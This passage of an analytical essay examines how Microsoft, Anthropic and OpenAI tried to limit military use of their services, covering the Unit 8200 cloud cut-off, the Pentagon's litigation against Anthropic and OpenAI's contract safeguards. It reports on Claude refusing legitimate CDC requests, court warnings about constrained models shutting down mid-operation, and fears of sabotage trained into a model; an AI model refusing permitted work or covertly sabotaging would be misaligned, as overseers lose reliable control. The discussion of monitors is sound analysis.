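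Microsoft still sells the ministry software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services such as translation, and it helps protect Israel's networks against cyberattacks. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the staff campaign No Azure for Apartheid, told The Verge that "the vast majority of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military remains intact." Microsoft's list of what it still supplies is consistent with his claim, but the claim can't be checked exactly because nobody has published what the disabled services were worth.

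After the October 7 attack, Microsoft had given the Israeli government emergency help to find hostages, and it says it approved some requests and refused others. That would be a good earlier example of a supplier using its judgment during a war, but the only account comes from Microsoft, which hasn't said what it refused.

### Whether the work moved elsewhere

Unit 8200 had seven weeks between the Guardian's article and Microsoft's announcement. The newspaper's sources said the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article and planned to put them on Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. The Israeli press also reported that the unit had expected the cut-off and made extra backups.

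Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that the unit lost Microsoft's AI analysis tools as well as its storage, and that moving to another provider would take time and technical work. The newspaper expected the unit to go on gathering intelligence, but thought the analysis the military used to prepare strikes in Gaza might become less efficient for a while.

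A criminal case in the United States suggests that the move was incomplete. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 on the prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza whom American prosecutors accuse of joining the October 7 attack. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had collected 50 recordings of calls on his phone lines that day and given six to the FBI. It said in a document for the case that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them.

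Only one news outlet seems to have reported this, but the Shin Bet had little reason to invent a problem that would help the defendant. Perhaps Unit 8200 copied only some of its files, or the Shin Bet kept its recordings in an account that nobody backed up. The episode also shows that a cut-off can harm work that many critics of the surveillance would support, such as prosecuting people for the October 7 attack. The court had not ruled on the recordings when the report appeared, and the FBI's copies may still be usable.

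Replacing Microsoft was probably easy in the long run. Amazon and Google had beaten Microsoft for the Project Nimbus cloud contract, which reportedly stops them from denying service to particular Israeli government bodies. Nobody has confirmed that Unit 8200 moved its recordings to Amazon under that contract, but if it did, its new supplier, unlike Microsoft, had reportedly promised not to cut it off.

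### Staff, investors and the press

Employee complaints helped bring about the May review, which cleared Microsoft. Press reporting supplied the facts that led to a second review. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) credits both its own reporting and the Guardian's. But Microsoft published its May findings after the AP's February story, and reversed them only after the Guardian's.

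The protests peaked while the inquiry was running. In August 2025, current and former employees and local activists set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters, and late that month protesters occupied Smith's office until police removed them. Smith responded that the Israeli military's use of Azure "needs to be tested", according to Globes' *Microsoft president*. Microsoft fired two of the people who had occupied the office. Globes contrasted this with Google, which in 2024 fired about fifty employees within days of their protest against Nimbus.

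No Azure for Apartheid pointed out that Microsoft acted less than a month after the sit-in. The sit-in can't have caused the inquiry, which Microsoft had announced earlier in August, but it may have made the company act sooner or more publicly. Microsoft also faced questions from investors, and questions under European privacy law because the recordings were stored in the Netherlands. A UN commission had just concluded that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza, which Israel denies. These pressures came too close together to tell how much each one mattered, but without the Guardian's article Microsoft would probably still have been relying on its May findings.

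Investors had less effect after the cut-off. In December 2025, shareholders rejected a proposal for Microsoft to assess how well its human rights checks worked, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

In May 2026 EFF, an American digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and three other organisations in asking Microsoft to publish the findings of its investigation and suspend business tied to serious abuses. The same month, Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli business would leave. Israeli media linked the departure to violations of the company's code of ethics. Several other managers also reportedly left.

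On June 4, 2026, Microsoft closed the matter with a five-page summary. It had promised in August 2025 to share the inquiry's factual findings with the public, but the summary adds almost nothing to what Smith wrote that September and doesn't mention the departures. Most of it describes five changes that Microsoft is making:

- It will examine national security contracts more closely before signing them.
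- It will look again at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
- It will review periodically how its policies apply when a project or the political situation changes.
- It will give employees more guidance on what customers may and may not do.
- It has opened a channel through which employees can report misuse of its technology, anonymously if they wish.

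These changes address what went wrong inside the company, and the reporting channel might have caught the Azure project if one engineer had been willing to use it. But none of them gives outsiders access to the records, and Microsoft will still not open customers' files, so it will keep depending on journalists and on staff who speak up.

In July 2026 the Israeli news site Ynet reported that a Microsoft technician in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged colleagues to act. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that the encampment's organisers were still demanding in August that the company end its work for the Israeli military.

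### What the cut-off means for engagement

People who favour engagement can point to Microsoft as a supplier that set a limit, enforced it against a military during a war and kept the customer. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, argued that the case shows companies can use "kill switches" to limit government surveillance. If Microsoft had refused the project in 2021, it might have achieved less, because Unit 8200 might have gone to a provider that never cut it off.

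Critics respond that Microsoft helped the surveillance for years before stopping any of it. According to Israel Hayom, the military's own servers could not have handled data on that scale. By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had used the system and probably copied most of the recordings. Whether Microsoft reduced the harm by supplying the unit depends on how quickly another provider would have done so in 2021 and 2022 if Microsoft had refused, and whether that provider would have offered the same kind of separate area. Nobody has published evidence on either point.

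The cut-off has not spread to Microsoft's main competitors either. Amnesty International (2025) hoped it would send a signal to other companies, and Israel Hayom asked whether Amazon and Google would follow, but Google still had Israeli military contracts in October 2026.

Microsoft could enforce its terms because it hosted the data itself, its contract banned what the unit was doing, and journalists had sources inside the unit. An AI developer whose model runs on a military's classified network may have none of these advantages. The cut-off also gave customers a reason to avoid suppliers that can cut off their service. Israel Hayom wrote that the episode strengthened Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's argument that Israel should make its own security technology, and the US government has since demanded that its AI vendors have no such ability.

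## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200 because it hosted the unit's files. Anthropic had no such control over the Pentagon, since others ran the classified networks that Claude worked on. It relied instead on contract terms to stop the military from using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms for about two years, then told Anthropic to drop them. When the company refused, officials declared it a threat to national security.

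Anthropic sued in two courts, and the cases made public how a supplier's limits work on a military network. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts and ruled for Anthropic on August 27.

### How Claude reached classified networks

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. That November Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer the model to those agencies inside Palantir's software. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, also through partners. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200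 million. In August Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.

Anthropic was an eager supplier. Amodei wrote that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and he considers partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracies.

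Anthropic also gave the Pentagon a looser version of its strict usage policy. By January 2026, that version allowed Pentagon users to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Only the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place throughout.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those bans. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The company also cannot read the military's requests, or change or shut down a model that is already running. To replace a model, it has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The only safeguard built into Claude itself is its training, which may lead it to refuse some requests. Otherwise, Anthropic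 depended on the Pentagon to keep its word.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the same two. For three months from December 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

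Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance mainly on democratic grounds. AI can automatically combine scattered records, each harmless by itself, into a picture of any person's life, and do this for millions of people. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

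He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person. But he thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, and wrote that it had not accepted.

The Pentagon has a better answer to the objection about weapons than to the one about surveillance. Its own testers can judge better than a software company whether a weapon works in combat conditions, and Directive 3000.09 already requires them to test it. Testing doesn't resolve the objection about surveillance, because surveillance software could work perfectly and still do the harm Amodei feared.

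Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in either use. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes him as calling mass surveillance of Americans illegal and ruling out weapons that operate "without human involvement". The two restrictions could still have limited the Pentagon. Amodei argued that some mass surveillance is legal, and under the Pentagon's directive, a commander launching a weapon and leaving it to find its targets can count as human involvement. Michael's example of a drone swarm that attacks too fast for people to react also suggests that officials wanted more freedom than Parnell implied.

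Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

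Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal justification came later, in Michael's four-page risk memo dated March 2. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

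### Whether Anthropic objected to particular operations

Amodei said on February 26 that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation or tried to limit the use of Claude case by case. Michael contradicted this in his memo, writing that during active operations Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude that the existing contract clearly allowed. Freedberg (2026) also reported in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that the company had questioned Claude's reported use in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran.

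Michael made a narrower, more specific accusation in a court declaration. He said that one unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Lin found no evidence of whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object. The appeals court in Washington gave the episode more weight. It described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing overseas operation, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

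Both sides may be telling the truth if an executive raised a question and the company never turned it into an objection. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product has to ask questions to learn whether the customer is keeping its promises. Michael listed this question among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk, so other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask.

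### The Pentagon's case

Officials mainly argued that in a war, commanders who answer to an elected president must decide how to use lawful weapons and tools. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at the December 4 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, and Lin found no evidence that it wanted any other part in operational decisions. Still, an officer under missile attack can't wait for a company to pick up the phone, and its executives would not be accountable for the deaths if they refused.

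Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses when the military relies on it for critical missions, because commanders then cannot be sure what will work.

A constrained model might also fail in the middle of an operation without anyone at Anthropic intervening, because developers train models to refuse some requests and nobody can list in advance everything a model will refuse. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Washington, warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

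A similar problem had occurred outside the military in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix it. The agency was using the commercial model, which has more safeguards than Claude Gov, so the incident is weak evidence about how Claude would behave on a classified network. It does show that safeguards against misuse can block legitimate government work. The appeals court noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked tasks for government users more than once.

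The government also argued that it could not rule out sabotage. Its lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot check them the way it checks hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A developer that disapproved of a war could therefore train the next version of its model to reflect that disapproval, and testers might miss it.

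But every AI supplier poses that risk, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It also abandoned Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Its remaining argument was that officials did not trust Anthropic in particular.

These arguments give the Pentagon good reasons to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The Pentagon replied that ending its own contract was not enough, because contractors also built Claude into their products. That is a problem, since Claude had reached the classified networks this way. But Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary purchasing rules already cover risky subcontractors. The government's conduct also fits badly with a fear of sabotage. It required Anthropic to keep supplying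 Claude for up to six months, and Michael was still pursuing a deal the day after the designation.

### Two laws and two outcomes

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it |
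| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco (Judge Lin) | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| What the court reviewed | The designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Only the exclusion of Claude |
| Spring 2026 | March 26: Lin blocks all the measures | April 8: the judges refuse to pause the exclusion |
| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic wins | September 25: the Pentagon wins, 2–1 |

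In March 2026, Judge Lin wrote that the law did not support the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, 2026). Her injunction still left the Pentagon free to move to other AI providers (Lin, 2026).

The Washington judges were deciding only whether to pause the exclusion while the case went on. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military buys AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They expedited the case and heard arguments on May 19.

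In August Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in the posts announcing the punishment. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, and nobody in the government had called the company a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

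Lin also ruled that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted. She read the 2010 law as aimed at hidden sabotage, such as malicious code, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had taken the required step of considering milder measures. The government conceded that he had no legal authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin permanently blocked the designation, though MeriTalk noted that the department could still lawfully choose another vendor.

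A month later Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk that the law covered, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also rejected the retaliation claim because, in their view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon saw as essential, not because the company supports regulating AI. They found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. They wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was a job for the president and the secretary.

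Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate a product, and that its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. One uses the word "adversary", which is hard to apply to a company for insisting on a clause that the Pentagon had accepted for two years. The 2018 law doesn't, so a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks could arguably be "any person" who manipulates how a product works, even with good motives. Henderson's dissent shows that the wording doesn't require this reading.

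Both courts applied the same Constitution, so the wording can't explain why they disagreed about free speech. The judges disagreed about the government's motive, and they were also judging different acts. Lin reviewed the angry posts themselves and an order to contractors that the government no longer defended. The Washington judges reviewed only the formal exclusion, which a contract dispute explains more plausibly. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Lin, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee, so politics is at most part of the explanation.

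Both rulings can be in effect at once. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and military contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic, but the 2018 law still bars Claude from the Pentagon's own systems and from its contractors' work on them.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

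The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the same court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

In March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads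 off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

Michael also said that all of Palantir's work, including the Maven targeting system, had moved "months ago". A BBC report of October 5, as summarised by the South Korean news site iNews24, said the Pentagon had now stopped using Claude but had missed its end-of-August target because the model was built into many systems. The summary mentions Maven as one of the places where the military had used Claude. It puts the delay at about two months, although early October is only five weeks after the end of August. The BBC's account casts doubt on the official timetable but does not establish when Claude left Maven.

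Even according to the official timetable, the military kept using Claude on classified networks for months after Hegseth called it a security risk, during what the appeals court described as an active military conflict.

Officials say they lost nothing by switching. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that replacing Anthropic's AI had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Both men had reasons to present the change as a success, and neither gave any measurements. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could accomplish what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed GenAI.mil's setup, complaining that they couldn't build AI agents or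 use it inside an email inbox, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude is the better model.

Michael thought the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever happened with Anthropic. If Anthropic's early lead gave it any bargaining power, its refusal prompted the Pentagon to make sure no later supplier has as much.

### The exception at the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications, still used an Anthropic model. On April 7, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its new model Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports that month, the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos. On April 17, White House officials and Amodei discussed working together on it.

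In June Freedberg reported that the NSA was using Mythos. A new presidential memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict government use, but Freedberg reported that it allowed a waiver for needs like the NSA's. It is unclear whether Anthropic's two restrictions apply to the NSA. If they do, the ban on mass surveillance of Americans would matter more there than almost anywhere else in the government.

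Lin treated the talks over Mythos as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. The talks also suggest that a supplier has more bargaining power when the government cannot easily replace its model. The government was willing to make an exception for Mythos, which it apparently could not get elsewhere, but it replaced Claude with rivals' models within months.

### What the limits changed while they held

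There is no public evidence that either restriction ever stopped the military from doing something. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, they had not been a barrier to the military's use of Claude. Perhaps the Pentagon didn't want to use Claude for autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans in those years. If it had secretly used Claude for either, Anthropic would probably not have known.

The restrictions also allowed most military uses. As long as people approved the attacks, analysts could use Claude to speed up target selection, the use that worries many critics most.

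Defenders of the limits can reply that they were meant for the future, since AI models are improving quickly and a ban that requires no sacrifice today could prevent a serious abuse in a few years. This is a good reason to want such clauses, but these two disappeared from the Pentagon's main supply of AI as soon as officials thought they might matter. Limits give little protection in the cases they were written for if they last only until the customer objects.

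There is also no sign that working closely with the Pentagon helped Anthropic change the department's policies. Amodei explained to Michael how Anthropic's models fail, in what Lin called a respectful exchange, and offered to help make them more reliable. During the talks, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts.

Supplying Claude also helped the military adopt language models sooner. Without Anthropic, the Pentagon would probably have had to wait for a rival to get the same security approvals. OpenAI, Google and others reached agreements for classified networks between February and May 2026, more than a year after Claude became available to defence agencies, although they might have moved faster if Anthropic had not been there first. People who think most of this work helps defend democracies will see the earlier adoption as a benefit, while those who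 think AI targeting kills more civilians will see it as a harm.

### What refusing cost

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company told the court that if the full ban stayed in place, it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, including 50 to 100 percent of its sales to defence contractors and other clients tied to the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year dropped Claude from its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

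These are mostly forecasts that Anthropic made to persuade a judge. The government pointed to news reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing in April and June. Lin gave those reports little weight because she had already blocked the measures in March. By September, Anthropic estimated its losses from the designation at billions of dollars, according to Reuters. Even if that figure is too high, the threatened penalty was many times larger than the contract.

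Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors to see. Several trade associations told her their members feared similar treatment. By May, eight other companies had agreed to let the Pentagon use their technology on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The contracts were also valuable, so fear was not the only reason, and xAI had accepted such terms before the government punished Anthropic.

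Anthropic kept speaking publicly after losing the military's business, and it won a public argument that it could not have had under a quiet contract. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists court briefs supporting the company from 149 former judges, former service secretaries and retired senior officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

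### Whether anyone else took up the two exceptions

Anthropic's rivals adopted the wording more than the substance. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon while saying it shared Anthropic's concerns. Google's April 2026 agreement also mentions both uses, but its wording does not bind the Pentagon. Still, Google had dropped its own bans on weapons and surveillance in 2025, so its contract probably mentions these subjects only because of the dispute.

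The courts have not ruled on whether the military may use AI in these two ways. Lin decided that the government may not punish a company for criticising it, and the appeals court decided that the Pentagon may exclude a company whose terms it considers dangerous. If Anthropic wins its remaining appeals, companies will be freer to refuse publicly, but the Pentagon can still buy from a supplier that doesn't object.

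Congress could put either limit into law. It had enacted neither by April 2026, although a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The 2010 law gave Congress one check on the designation by requiring the secretary to tell the relevant committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices to committees in March, and none contained that explanation.

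## OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

On February 27, 2026, hours after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic had lost its government business for refusing that standard. OpenAI argued that it could still keep its models from being used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, mainly because it would run its own safeguards and keep its staff close to the users.

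### The red lines and the safeguards

OpenAI published an account of the agreement on February 28 and added to it on March 2. It names three red lines: nobody may use OpenAI's models for mass surveillance of Americans, to control autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes decisions automatically, as a "social credit" system would. Anthropic had insisted on bans on surveillance and weapons but not on automated decisions. OpenAI lists five protections for these red lines:

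- The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI does not put them on "edge" devices, meaning machines such as drones that run the software themselves.
- OpenAI controls the safety stack, including the classifiers, and will not supply models without safety training.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop".
- The contract restricts certain uses.
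- OpenAI can end the contract if the government violates it.

OpenAI claimed that this gave its agreement more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim has some support on paper, since Anthropic's monitor could neither block a military request nor report one to Anthropic. OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

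Outsiders cannot confirm this because the full contract is secret. Biddle obtained an amendment dated February 27 that has a section called "System Oversight", but the government had blacked out all of the section's text. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. OpenAI may have won terms its rivals did not, but the comparison is weak evidence because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

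### What the weapons clause forbids

In the published contract text, the Pentagon agrees not to use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit is much narrower than OpenAI's red line, which covers all autonomous weapons. The clause applies only where some other rule already requires human control, and there may be no such rule. No US statute bans lethal autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 lets a commander launch a weapon and leave it to find its own targets. So the clause probably allowed the military to use OpenAI's models in an approved autonomous weapon from the day the company signed.

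The Pentagon can also change the policy that the clause depends on. If it removed every requirement for human judgment from the directive, the clause as published would forbid only what statutes forbid.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen the limits. The published text supports this only in part. A sentence about testing weapons before the military deploys them cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the one document given a date. The sentence about human control has no date, and the paragraph on intelligence refers to "applicable" directives, which would normally mean whichever are in force at the time. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that OpenAI's national security lead said the company had intended "all lawful use" to mean the law as it stood at signing, but objects that contract law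 does not usually work that way.

A contract can keep one version of a standard in force after the standard changes, if its terms specify this. The unpublished text of OpenAI's contract may do so. This began to matter in practice in June 2026, when the president ordered an update to the 2023 directive. But even if the contract keeps the 2023 version in force, that version allows autonomous weapons.

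OpenAI argues more convincingly that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the weapon itself, and that the contract covers only the cloud. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre to choose targets, and armies constantly jam each other's links. The cloud-only rule therefore keeps OpenAI's models out of many weapons without anyone having to interpret a policy. It does not rule out a weapon that keeps its connection, or a system at a base that assigns targets to a swarm.

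Nor does it affect the use of models to recommend targets to people. The military has used ChatGPT, among other models, in the Maven targeting system since moving the system off Claude. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a Georgetown University research centre, worries about people relying too much on AI when making complicated decisions in command centres, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. None of OpenAI's red lines covers such reliance, as long as a person makes the final choice.

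### The surveillance clause before and after March 2

Under the first published version, the Pentagon would handle private information in line with existing law, including the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence collection. That version also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so it might have allowed monitoring with some constraints.

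Laperruque (2026), a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, points out in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that those laws have coexisted with mass surveillance. Laperruque notes that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a provision of FISA. Agencies rely on Executive Order 12333 when they buy large sets of personal data from commercial brokers. Those purchases seem to have been central to the dispute with Anthropic, and the text OpenAI published on February 28 did not mention them.

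Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security work, did not seem to think this was a gap. When an X user asked her whether the Pentagon could gather or analyse commercially available data at scale under the contract, she replied that it had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) showed she was wrong. A declassified report from 2022 describes purchases of such data, and the Pentagon once told Senator Ron Wyden that its lawyers had approved the Defense Intelligence Agency's use of bought location data. If OpenAI's negotiators shared Mulligan's belief, they accepted "all lawful purposes" without knowing what the government considered lawful.

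Some OpenAI employees openly questioned the deal, The Decoder reported. Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent in a day, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. On March 2, Altman told staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", although he had been trying to calm the dispute (Fortune, 2026). He announced new contract language the same day.

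| | Text published February 28 | Added March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | No intentional domestic surveillance; no "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | The ban covers buying or using it for these purposes |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not mentioned | The Pentagon "affirmed" that they will not use the service; they would need a new agreement |

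The language on purchased data is the most valuable concession OpenAI is known to have won. It restricts something the Pentagon believes it may legally do, so it is stricter than "all lawful purposes". It also records the Pentagon's understanding of the limit, which would make it harder for officials to claim later that they had never agreed to it.

Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Laperruque explains that when the government buys data in bulk, it generally treats any information about Americans as incidentally collected. US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of them were American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, and the military could say it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

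The word "surveillance" is also a problem, because the government has long argued that it covers collecting data but not searching data the government already has. OpenAI's new clause partly avoids this by covering the "use" of purchased data. Laperruque still could not tell whether the clause would stop the military from building profiles of people who had visited certain websites. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, doubted that the Pentagon would regard such profiles as surveillance.

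Excluding intelligence agencies would rule out some of the worst possibilities, and Laperruque called the exclusion meaningful. But it appears only in OpenAI's description of what the Pentagon had affirmed, not in the two clauses that OpenAI published. Carson did not believe the exclusion was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. An intelligence agency might also get around it by joining a task force with other units or asking another part of the Pentagon to run its requests.

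Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place, so the exclusion may be temporary. In August an NSA official said the agency wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

Altman made his announcement before the two sides had formally signed the revised agreement, which was still unsigned on March 3, according to an Axios report cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). When critics asked for the full text, Mulligan replied that she was not "obligated to share contract language". The law professor Alan Rozenshtein told The Intercept that only publishing the contract could settle the matter. He suspected either that OpenAI knew its red lines were fake or that it and the Pentagon understood the contract differently.

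### How far classifiers and engineers can enforce the limits

OpenAI relies on its technical safeguards to prevent uses that the contract's wording may not rule out. The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says such guardrails cannot prevent mass surveillance because they do not always work as designed. Boaz Barak of OpenAI had argued that they need not be perfect, because mass surveillance takes so many requests.

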